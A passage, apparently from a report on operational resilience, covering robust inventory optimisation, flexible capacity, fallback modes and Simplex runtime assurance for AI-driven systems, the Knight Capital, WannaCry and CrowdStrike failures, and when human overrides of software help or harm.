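A penalty and CVaR both fail if the records contain no shock. CVaR gives each of the worst 1% of days 100 times its normal weight, but a shock with an estimated probability of zero still gets no weight.

Robust optimisation avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. If a shock is on the list of scenarios, the highest daily cost is 4,000 without a reserve and 20 with one, so the optimiser keeps the reserve. It would do the same for a shock that comes once in a thousand years, but it doesn't account for shocks missing from the list.

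*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes a method that uses probabilities without needing exact figures. Managers specify a set of probability distributions that fit what they know, and the optimiser picks the plan with the lowest average cost under its worst distribution. Suppose the daily chance of a shock is somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. The average daily cost is then between 4 and 40 without a reserve, and 20 with one, whatever the chance. The optimiser keeps the reserve because 20 is less than the worst-case 40.

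Keeping the reserve costs 16 a day more than keeping nothing if the true chance is 0.1%, and saves 20 a day if it is 1%. The decision depends on the top of the range. If the range stopped at 0.4%, the worst average loss without a reserve would be 16 a day, less than the 20 the reserve costs, so the optimiser would drop it. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) points out that the two ordinary methods are extremes of this one. A set with a single distribution gives the usual average-cost problem, and a set with every possible distribution gives robust optimisation.

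Managers can estimate the range from their records. One shock in 500 days suggests a chance of 0.2% a day, but if the true chance were 0.95%, the warehouse would still see one shock or none about 5% of the time, so roughly 1% is a reasonable upper limit. The optimiser that used the raw frequency from the latest 90 days dropped its reserve as soon as those days contained no shock. One that uses the upper limit would need about 600 days without a shock to rule out a chance of 0.5%, below which the reserve doesn't pay for itself. With only 90 days of data it would never drop the reserve, because having less data widens the range and raises the upper limit.

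### The price of robustness

Planning for the worst case gets expensive when many things can go wrong. Suppose a warehouse has ten suppliers, and each has a 1% chance of delivering 20 units too few on any given day. A reserve unit can replace a unit from any of them. Planning for all ten to fall short at once requires 200 reserve units, although such a day would almost never happen if the failures are independent.

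In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim limit how much worse a protected plan performs than the best unprotected one when nothing goes wrong. They do this with a budget of uncertainty, written Γ. The optimiser must find a plan that works if any Γ of the uncertain quantities take their worst values together while the rest take their normal values.

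| Γ: supplier failures covered | Reserve units | Cost per day | Days when more suppliers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 in 234 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | None |

Planning for ten failures instead of two costs another 160 a day and prevents shortages that cost less than 0.5 a day on average. Bertsimas and Sim also showed that Γ can grow much more slowly than the number of uncertain quantities. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, a plan that allows for 24 errors out of 100 has at most about a 1% chance of failing. With 200 errors, it has to allow for 34 to keep the same limit. Γ therefore grows with the square root of the number of errors, as buffers do in staffing and safety stock.

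The saving disappears if the suppliers fail together. A flood that closes all ten leaves the warehouse 200 units short, and a reserve of 40 covers a fifth of that. Managers can allow for this by treating suppliers on the same flood plain as a single risk, but they need to know where the factories are.

### Flexible capacity as a cheaper buffer

A factory that can switch products can use its existing capacity as a buffer. *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991) examines how much switching a company needs. It begins with two plants, each able to make 100 units a year of one product. Demand for each product is 50, 100 or 150 units with equal chance. The company sells 167 units a year on average, because one plant often has spare capacity while the other cannot meet demand. If both plants can make both products, average sales rise to 178. Without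 flexibility, the company would have to add 30 units of capacity to sell that many, and would use a smaller share of its capacity than before.

Equipping every plant to build every product is expensive, so Jordan and Graves simulated ten plants and ten products to see how well a company could do with less flexibility. Each plant could make 100 units, and demand for each product averaged 100 units with a standard deviation of 40.

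| What the plants can make | Average sales |
|---|---|
| One product each | 853 |
| Two products each, in five separate pairs of plants | 896 |
| Two products each, in one closed chain | 950 |
| All ten products each | 954 |

In the chain, plant 1 makes products A and J, plant 2 makes B and A, plant 3 makes C and B, and so on round to plant 10. Suppose demand for A is high and demand for D is low. Plant 4, which makes D and C, has time to spare and takes over some of C. That frees plant 3 to make more B, which frees plant 2 to make more A. Plant 4's spare capacity therefore helps meet demand for A, although no plant can make both A and D. If the plants were linked in separate pairs, spare capacity at one could help only the other plant in its pair. The last link, which closes the circle, raises sales from 929 to 950.

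The chain gives 96% of the benefit of full flexibility with ten extra links instead of 90. In a case based on 16 General Motors cars and their assembly plants, with adjusted figures, six extra links gave 94% of the benefit instead of the 110 needed for full flexibility. Many different sets of six worked about equally well, so a company can choose the cheapest. The same idea might suit hospitals, where each nurse could train for one neighbouring ward instead of all of them.

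Flexibility is a poor defence against a shock that hits everything at once. With the figures above, the approximate formula in Jordan and Graves's appendix gives a gain from one closed chain of about 109 units of sales if demands for the ten products are independent, 41 if they have a correlation of 0.5, and nothing if they always rise and fall together. In the last case, no plant is idle when another is short of capacity, so only extra capacity or stock would help.

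Shortages that move between stages of production can also go unnoticed. In a two-stage example from MIT OpenCourseWare, one pattern of demand leaves the first stage 50 units short and the second with enough, while another, equally likely pattern does the reverse. Each stage has an average shortfall of 25 units, which might look tolerable to its manager, but the supply chain as a whole is 50 units short under either pattern.

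### Sizing buffers without probabilities

Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit a company that supplied Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the method Ford then developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nobody could estimate the chance of a closure at each of the 4,400 sites of Ford's direct suppliers, so the team decided to work out first what a closure would do, and to consider its likelihood only for the sites where it mattered.

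The method uses two measures. Time-to-recover is how long a site would need to return to full operation after a disruption. Time-to-survive is how long the rest of the company could carry on without losses while that site was closed. A computer model removes one site at a time and finds the best response, which may be to move stock, use another supplier or idle a plant. For a single product with no choice of response, the calculation reduces to:

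units lost = max(daily demand × time-to-recover − stock − supply from elsewhere, 0)

Of the three medicine warehouses, the stocked one ships 100 cartons a day and has 200 in reserve, so its time-to-survive is two days. If its supplier needs ten days to recover, it falls 800 cartons short. Preventing this with stock alone would require a reserve of 1,000 cartons, which would cost $150 a day if storage costs rise in proportion. Combining the existing 200 cartons with the second supplier, whose deliveries start on the third day, would also prevent any shortfall and would cost $60 a day.

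The combination also protects against a wrong estimate. If the supplier actually needs 20 days to recover, the warehouse with 1,000 cartons runs out halfway through, while the one with two suppliers keeps going. Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they would recover, so Ford first calculates time-to-survive, which doesn't depend on their estimates, and questions suppliers closely about recovery where that time is short.

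Of the 4,534 sites in the analysis, 2,773 could close for their full recovery time without Ford losing any production, while closing another 408 would have a very high impact. The amount Ford spent at a site was unrelated to the damage its closure would do. Some of the largest risks were in cheap, standard parts, including a low-cost sensor that the purchasing staff had paid little attention to. Ford had also been monitoring more than 400 sites that posed hardly any risk. It could therefore improve resilience partly by moving effort from those sites to riskier ones, rather than adding more.

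Simchi-Levi and colleagues, several of whom worked at Ford, report the risks that the model found but not how much Ford lost in later disruptions. They suggest cutting stock where time-to-survive is very long. That is reasonable if one site closes at a time, but the extra stock may be useful if several close at once. The model can simulate joint closures, though someone has to decide which ones to try. Even where the possible loss is large, Ford still has to judge whether a closure is likely enough to justify an expensive buffer.

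### Tests of learning systems with built-in protection

Researchers have begun to build these protections into policies that learn by trial and error. Hard limits had the clearest effect in *Constrained Deep Inventory Management Using Forward-Backward SDEs* (2026). The worst stock position in the simulation was +0.159 with a limit for every product, and −5.320 when the same learned policy ran without those limits. However, limits don't guarantee good service. Another policy in the study met only 56% of demand with all its limits in place.

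The evidence for CVaR is more mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation in which demand usually averages three units but is much higher one time in five. A rule that aimed to improve the worst 5% of outcomes raised their average only from −57.5 to −55.3, with no loss of average return. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports better results from supply chains with several stages. Policies with a CVaR limit did much better in the worst cases than policies trained only on average profit, though often slightly worse in ordinary ones.

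A policy has few extreme losses to learn from. In 500 days of records, the worst 1% is five days. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates very large losses from the pattern of moderately large ones. This could work for demand spikes, where a huge spike is a larger version of a common one. It is less likely to work for a supplier's closure, since short delivery delays may have different causes. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) describes another risk, which arises when a company learns order quantities from limited data for many similar products or sites. Some of those quantities will be badly wrong by chance, and these errors add to the worst losses.

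For distributionally robust methods, the choice of which set of probability distributions to guard against matters a great deal. In a small simulation in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025), a method that learned the shape of this set from data had average costs 50.8% lower than those of a conventional robust method, which had presumably spent a lot guarding against unlikely patterns of demand.

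A set can also leave out the pattern that occurs. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (Leng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied stations where electric-car drivers swap empty batteries for full ones. Its policy assumes that the next period's demand will on average equal the latest demand, but otherwise allows any distribution up to the station's capacity. The policy did best when demand varied widely and past data was scarce. Its advantage shrank when demand was easier to predict or when the assumption about averages was less reliable.

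Adapting quickly can replace some of the protection that a fixed buffer gives. Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, simulated a used-car dealer whose software keeps learning how many cars to buy and what price to offer each customer. Changing prices was enough to handle seasonal swings and shocks to either demand or supply. When demand and supply shocks hit together, software that adapted both prices and purchases earned 9.2% more than the best alternative that adapted only one, and 11.8% more in a long disruption. The gain came partly from the software having learned to keep a buffer by holding on to more stock during the recovery.

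All of these tests ran in simulations whose designers chose the shocks. They show that the methods can make learned policies keep more protection, but not how much of that protection would help in a real disruption.

### Why a reserve may not be there when it is needed

Reserves decay as medicine expires, batteries lose charge, and workers forget a second job they never practise. If a fifth of the units in a reserve no longer work, a warehouse that needs 20 working units has to keep 25, and the failures may go unnoticed until the shock. The simplest remedy is to use the reserve in ordinary operation. A warehouse that ships 100 cartons a day, oldest first, replaces a 200-carton reserve every two days, and building a plant's second product every month confirms that the plant can still make it.

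*Can your supply chain be both resilient and efficient?* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, bases a broader argument on this. It recommends "dual-purpose" measures, such as safety stock and the ability to vary production, which help on ordinary days as well as in a crisis. Insurance and backup suppliers that stay idle in normal times help only in a crisis. Its examples include Procter & Gamble, whose existing safety stock helped it meet the pandemic surge in demand for cleaning products. It is also easier to make an optimiser keep dual-purpose measures, because some of their benefit appears in everyday data.

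But the same carton can't cover both ordinary variation and a closure. If ordinary variation uses 66 of the 200 cartons in a busy week, only 134 remain for a closure that begins at the end of it. Managers need to add the two requirements, or set a hard minimum for the closure and let the software use only the stock above it. They also need a rule for who may release that reserve and how soon to refill it. After a shock that affects everyone, companies could cause a second shortage if they all refilled immediately, so they may do better to spread out their orders, as funds can with staggered trading rules.

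A well-kept reserve, like the firebreaks in the model forest, may also protect against the wrong shock. Markolf and colleagues see this risk in systems tuned to one set of conditions. Extra cartons help when a supplier closes, but not when a cyberattack stops the warehouse's own computers or a flood reaches the shelves. Simchi-Levi and colleagues offer a partial answer, that the damage often depends on how long a site is closed and not on why. A buffer sized for a ten-day closure works for a fire, a strike or a bankruptcy at the supplier, as long as it is kept where the same event can't reach it.

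Backup suppliers and other shared reserves cover more kinds of shock than a stockpile of one product, but other companies may need them at the same time. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that when a supplier fails, all its customers may lose their supply at once and turn to the remaining suppliers. If three warehouses each count on the same spare 100 cartons a day, each one's computer will show an unlimited time-to-survive, yet two of the three would get nothing. A company can solve this for itself by paying for a contract that reserves the capacity.

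## What should take over when the AI fails or meets conditions it was not built for?

A reserve of beds or medicine is of little use if the software that allocates it stops working. Organisations also need a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating that takes over when the main system fails or staff can't trust it.

### Five decisions about a fallback

Managers have to decide what triggers the fallback, what simpler rule takes over, what minimum service it must sustain, how long it can run and how control returns to the main system. Suppose a hospital with 100 beds uses software to assign patients to beds. The hospital admits 30 patients and discharges 30 each day, and a data feed from the patient records updates the software after each change. Ten beds are empty at noon, when the feed stops.

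**Trigger.** A broken data feed looks the same on screen as a quiet afternoon. If patients keep arriving at 1.25 an hour, up to five of the ten beds that the software lists as free will be occupied by four o'clock. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two simple checks that engineers use in aircraft. The first is a heartbeat, a signal that a component sends regularly even when it has nothing to report, so that silence means a fault. The second rejects values outside a reasonable range. The hospital could switch to its fallback after 15 minutes without a heartbeat, or if the feed reports 130 patients in 100 beds.

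If the software that assigns hospital beds fails, a simpler rule can take over. Every ward phones a coordinator once an hour to report its empty beds, and the coordinator gives the most urgent patient the first suitable one. This rule doesn't account for future needs as the software does, so the hospital might add a fixed reserve, such as one single room for an infectious patient.

The minimum service is a bed within two hours for every emergency patient, with no bed assigned to two patients. Planned surgery isn't part of the minimum, so the coordinator can postpone it. The minimum determines how many people the fallback needs. If finding a bed by phone takes 20 minutes, one coordinator can place three patients an hour, which is enough on average but not when five arrive in an hour.

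The number of people needed to take over depends on how long the outage lasts. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found that 58% of the disrupted US hospital services recovered within six hours and 8% took more than 48 hours. Hospitals that a cyberattack forces to work without their computers do so for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. One coordinator can cover an afternoon, but 24 days would require several trained people. If the hospital postponed five operations a day, 120 patients would be waiting by the end.

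When the feed comes back, the software's list stays wrong until staff enter what happened during the outage, as with Southwest's crew records in December 2022. An eight-hour outage leaves 20 admissions and discharges to enter, and a 24-day outage leaves 1,440. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the trigger clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition. A latched system suits the hospital better, and the coordinator would return control to the software only after staff had walked round the wards and found that their count matched the screen.

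### Noticing that conditions have changed

The software's forecasts can also go wrong while the feed works perfectly. This happens after a distribution shift, a change that makes current conditions differ from the data an AI system was built on. Software can check for a shift in its inputs or in its errors. An input check might detect that twice as many patients as usual have a cough, before anyone knows how many will need a bed. But it would miss a change in how doctors treat the same kinds of patients, such as admitting people they used to send home. Comparing forecasts with actual admissions would reveal both changes, but only after the forecasts have started to fail.

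Suppose the errors in a daily admissions forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five patients, and errors on different days are independent. A new strain of flu then adds five patients a day. The table compares four rules for raising an alarm.

| Alarm when admissions exceed the forecast by | False alarms in normal conditions | Average time to detect the flu |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 in a day | 58 a year | 2 days |
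| More than 10 in a day | 8 a year | 6 days |
| More than 15 in a day | 1 every two years | 44 days |
| More than 3.8 a day, averaged over a week | 1 a year | 9 days |

Averaging over a week cancels out much of the random error, so the weekly-average rule has far fewer false alarms than the 10-patient rule and takes only about three days longer to raise an alarm. That would be too slow in a sudden emergency, so the hospital could run it alongside the 15-patient rule, which would have an 84% chance of catching a jump of 20 patients on the first day.

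How readily a hospital should switch to the fallback depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an unnecessary switch wastes 10 hours of staff time, while missing a real shift in conditions wastes 190. The hospital should then switch whenever the chance of a real shift is above 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%. By this calculation, it should accept many false alarms for each real one.

But false alarms also make people stop trusting the system. Hobbs and colleagues describe software in F-16 fighters that takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off, leaving them with no protection. Designers can tolerate many more false alarms in lift doors, because reopening for nobody wastes a few seconds, while closing on a person can injure them.

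A system can also respond in stages. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that a vehicle or robot should first tighten the limits on its AI as uncertainty grows, then block individual actions, and hand over to a backup only if that isn't enough. Hospital bed software could likewise keep suggesting beds while a person confirms each one. Zheng and colleagues warn that an alarm threshold based on testing is evidence of where the system tends to fail but doesn't guarantee safety.

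### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a design, called the Simplex architecture, that can provide a guarantee. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea using two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to prove correct. The other is slow and simple, and has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is always correct even though the fast program is unproven.

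With a moving machine, it may be impossible to check whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If not, the system rejects the command or switches to the simple controller. Consider a car driving towards a wall:

maximum safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

If the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and the wall is 36 metres away, the maximum safe speed is 24 metres per second, or about 86 km/h. At 30 metres per second, the car will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. The monitor therefore has to switch to the brakes before the car passes the maximum safe speed, without waiting for visible trouble.

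The guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can update an AI without proving the whole system safe again. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The simple controller can be much less capable than the main one. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the older 747's, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions the backup can handle.

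Engineers don't always have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this step. Returning control to the AI has received less attention. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design stays in charge permanently. The paper introduces a way to switch back to the AI and retrain it after its mistake.

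### Why a hospital can't simply stop

Simplex needs a set of conditions in which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle in clear air while someone solves the problem, until it runs low on fuel. But a hospital that stops assigning beds leaves patients in ambulances, a warehouse that stops shipping leaves clinics without medicine, and a trading firm that stops trading still owns shares that may be losing value.

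Engineers also know how fast a car can brake, but nobody knows the largest number of patients who might arrive tomorrow, so the hospital can guarantee beds only under stated conditions. With ten empty beds, no discharges and at most two arrivals an hour, the fallback can find a bed for everyone who arrives over the next five hours. If a bus crash brings 15 people at once, that guarantee no longer holds, however well staff follow the procedure.

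Single rules are easier to guarantee. Each time the bed software assigns a bed, a small program can first check that the bed is empty and suits the patient's needs, much as Sha's system checks the sorted list. This can prevent the software from giving two patients the same bed if the record of empty beds is correct, but it can't guarantee that a bed will be available.

### Knight Capital, WannaCry and CrowdStrike

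Three well-documented failures show what happens when parts of a fallback are missing. None began with an AI model's mistake, but a company that runs AI on the same kinds of computers and networks has the same weaknesses.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013) describes a software failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old routine, so customers' orders on 1 August started that routine on the eighth server. The routine no longer counted how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders.

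In 45 minutes, the server turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of bets against other shares, and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started the old routine on those as well.

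Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held these trades, but the limit didn't stop any orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have exceeded the limit in about a second. An automatic stop would have shut off the router before anyone understood the fault, and staff could then have looked for the cause. Knight's failed repair also shows that the previous version of a program isn't a safe fallback unless someone has tested it recently.

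The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 hit hospitals that had a fallback. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. The ransomware locked staff out of computers at 34 trusts. The other 46 had switched off email and other systems as a precaution, or depended on systems they shared with an infected trust. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled.

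Hospitals went back to pen and paper, and 20 of the 25 infected trusts with acute hospitals kept treating emergency patients all weekend. The other five had to send some patients elsewhere. The Department of Health had written a response plan but never tested it locally, so staff didn't know whom to tell, and some called the police. Many couldn't email national officials, so they used WhatsApp on their own phones. The paper records worked better than the communication between organisations, so a fallback plan should include a way to reach people when email is down.

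CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 exposed a mismatch in its security software, where one part expected 21 inputs and another supplied 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests and updates had not revealed this because they accepted anything in the 21st position. The new file looked for a specific value there, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing input. The file contained detection rules, not one of the company's AI models.

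*The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Staff had to repair each one by hand. Tully and colleagues detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The affected systems included those for scheduling staff and tracking patient flow, which bed software may depend on. They scanned hospital networks from outside, so they could see which services stopped responding but not how well staff coped.

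CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such updates in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of these computers first and waited an hour, it might have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Waiting too long is also risky. WannaCry infected many trusts that had not installed a security update released two months earlier. A staged release over hours or a few days avoids most of both risks.

### When the backup fails too

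A backup can fail for the same reason as the main system, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose a hospital's bed software and its backup are each down on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. But if both run on a cloud service that is down on 0.2% of days, they fail together on about one day in 500, or 20 times as often. Making the backup program more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all the joint failures come from the cloud.

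An outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 shows how this can happen even in a system designed with redundancy. Amazon ran several independent copies of a program that updates the network addresses of its database service, so that one could take over from another. One copy fell behind and installed an old list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists. That removed every address for the service in northern Virginia. None of the copies could repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand. The database recovered in about three hours, but services that depended on it had trouble for much of the day. Customers as far away as Britain, including Lloyds Bank, had problems too.

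An AI system and its backup can share a weak point without anyone noticing. A hospital might pay for a second AI model from another provider, but both providers might use the same cloud. Even on different clouds, both models would give wrong answers if they relied on the same faulty bed data. The phone-based fallback would also fail if the phones ran over the hospital's computer network and that network went down. Sha's condition for Simplex is that faults in the complex program cannot damage the simple one, and one way to meet it is to run the simple program on its own chip. The hospital's equivalent might be a printed list of beds, updated every few hours, and a few mobile phones.

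When a hospital has to turn patients away, neighbouring hospitals are also part of its backup. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one organisation to disruptions at nearby emergency departments. A hospital that plans to send patients to a neighbour needs to know how many the neighbour could take and whether the same attack could shut both down.

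### Can staff still run the manual process?

Hospitals call their manual methods downtime procedures. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for them and that using them is associated with a higher risk of medical error. The 2017 WannaCry attack is more encouraging, since most infected acute trusts kept emergency care going and NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. But the attack began on a Friday, a researcher stopped it spreading that evening, and only two hospitals were still diverting patients by Tuesday. The NHS also had far less AI to replace then. A hospital that has since handed bed assignment to software may find the manual process harder, especially if staff have lost practice.

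A drill can show a hospital whether its own plan works. Managers could hide the bed software's screen for two hours on an ordinary afternoon while the software keeps running. Staff would assign beds by phone, and a supervisor who could still see the screen would step in if a patient was at risk. Afterwards, managers could compare the two records to see how often the phone count was wrong and how long patients waited. They should repeat the drill at night, when fewer trained people are on duty, and have staff practise entering the paper records afterwards. Neither the audit nor the CrowdStrike study can show how much drills help, because neither compared hospitals that held regular drills with hospitals that didn't.

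Returning to normal after a drill can itself cause an accident. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with made-up data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

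## When does human override protect the system, and when does it make things worse?

In a human override, a person changes or stops one decision made by a system that is still running and leaves its other decisions alone. Overrides can do harm as well as good. In 2012, for example, staff at Knight Capital spread a trading fault to more servers when they tried to repair it.

### What an override needs

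Suppose a lorry driver tells the manager of a medicine warehouse that the supplier's workers will strike for a week from Monday. The ordering software has just placed its usual order of 100 cartons a day. To prevent a shortage, the manager must realise that the usual order is wrong for that week, have the authority to change it, and do so before the supplier's last delivery. The strike must also be missing from the software's data, because otherwise the software may already have allowed for it and the manager would order the extra cartons twice. Even then, the override fails if the supplier doesn't have 700 extra cartons to send or the warehouse has no room for them.

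Knight's staff missed the warning emails, although they had the authority to act. Southwest's schedulers knew about their problem but couldn't use the airline's reserve pilots.

### Why overrides can lower average results and still help in a crisis

A reviewer who checks 1,000 of the software's decisions each week might correct 80% of the wrong ones but also spoil 5% of the right ones by changing them. In an ordinary week, the software gets 2% of decisions wrong, so the reviewer corrects 16 and spoils 49, a net increase of 33 errors. In a disrupted week, it gets 30% wrong, so the reviewer corrects 240 and spoils 35, a net reduction of 205. With the same judgement, the reviewer reduces errors overall only when the software gets more than about 6% of decisions wrong.

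Over a year with 50 ordinary weeks and two disrupted ones, the reviewer spoils 1,240 more decisions than they correct. The overrides would still be worthwhile if a decision in a disrupted week mattered at least four times as much as one in an ordinary week. But a six-month trial with no disrupted weeks would show only the harm from overrides.

The best-known field experiment fits this pattern. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha describe a retailer of replacement car parts that let its merchants override a data-driven planning tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) points out that growing products have little sales history, so one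 would expect software to make more mistakes with them.

Suppose growing products bring in a tenth of the retailer's profit. If overrides raise that part by 10% and lower the rest by 7.5%, total profit falls by 5.75%. If the retailer allows overrides only for growing products, total profit rises by 1%. Merchants might also do well when a supplier closes, since that situation has little history too. The experiment didn't test this, and it measured profit, not how well the retailer withstood shocks.

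The size of an override is another clue to whether it will help. In 2009, Fildes and colleagues examined forecasts at four supply-chain companies and found that small manual adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to improve them. A likely reason is that people make large changes when they have specific news, and small ones when a number just looks a little low to them. A company could therefore ask for a written reason with every override, which takes little effort when there is real news and discourages tinkering.

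### What people notice that software misses

Some overrides help because they account for something the system's objective leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, by van Donselaar and colleagues, examined orders for 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The automated system did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, or for the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers estimated that the managers' changes improved on the system because they took both into account. The changes also kept some staff time free on the busiest days, slack that the software's objective didn't include.

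The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. Recording overrides can therefore show what an objective is missing, and once a company adds it, nobody has to make the same correction every week. But managers may also have motives of their own. A manager who gets blamed for empty shelves but not for waste, for example, has a reason to order too much.

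The clearest evidence on unusual conditions comes from a classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which 69 people played an ordering game based on real sales data. Each person played up to three games, each with a different division of labour. The researchers compared average scores, where a higher score means more profit.

| Who decides each order | Score |
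|---|---|
| A standard formula | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The same model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person advised by both the formula and the model | 0.534 |

In the ordering games, players did best when they made every decision themselves and could read the language model's reasons. Giving the model occasional guidance worked no better than leaving it alone. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the ordering formula kept counting them as on the way. Suppose a warehouse has a target of 500 cartons, with 200 in stock and 300 on order. If the 300 are lost, the formula still adds them to the stock and orders nothing. From then on it behaves as if the target were 200, until someone deletes the missing order. The language model detected only some of the lost orders,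 and players often stepped in when it missed one. They also changed orders more after sudden jumps in demand.

People and AI together scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone. This is unusual, since such teams often failed to beat their better member in an analysis of many experiments that Baek and colleagues cite. Only one of the three games, taken separately, showed a clear average gain. The players had one product to think about, whereas the shoe company ECCO's software places about 10,000 orders a day. Baek and colleagues say that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could close the gap between deciding every order and guiding the model occasionally.

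### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a person with good judgement may be unable to use it after months of watching software get things right. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, with examples from chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate. Operators therefore have little to do most of the time, but must solve the hardest problems when something goes wrong.

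An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Before automation, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such preparation. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator may react too strongly and make the process swing between extremes. In a warehouse, a planner who has lost track of goods already on the way could cause similar swings in stock by ordering them again.

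According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people watching for rare faults can stay attentive for only about half an hour when little happens on the screen. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If a supplier delivers slightly less each week and the software orders slightly more, the warehouse's stock looks normal until the supplier can't deliver any more.

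When a computer makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to these difficulties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with anchoring, in which people who see an AI system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example becomes less attentive after a long run of good decisions, and now corrects only 20% of wrong decisions and spoils only 1% of right ones. In an ordinary week, the reviewer corrects four decisions and spoils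 ten, which is better than before. In a disrupted week, the reviewer corrects 60 instead of 240. A company that judged its overrides by ordinary weeks would see an improvement and miss the loss of most of its protection in disrupted weeks.

### Does using AI weaken skills?

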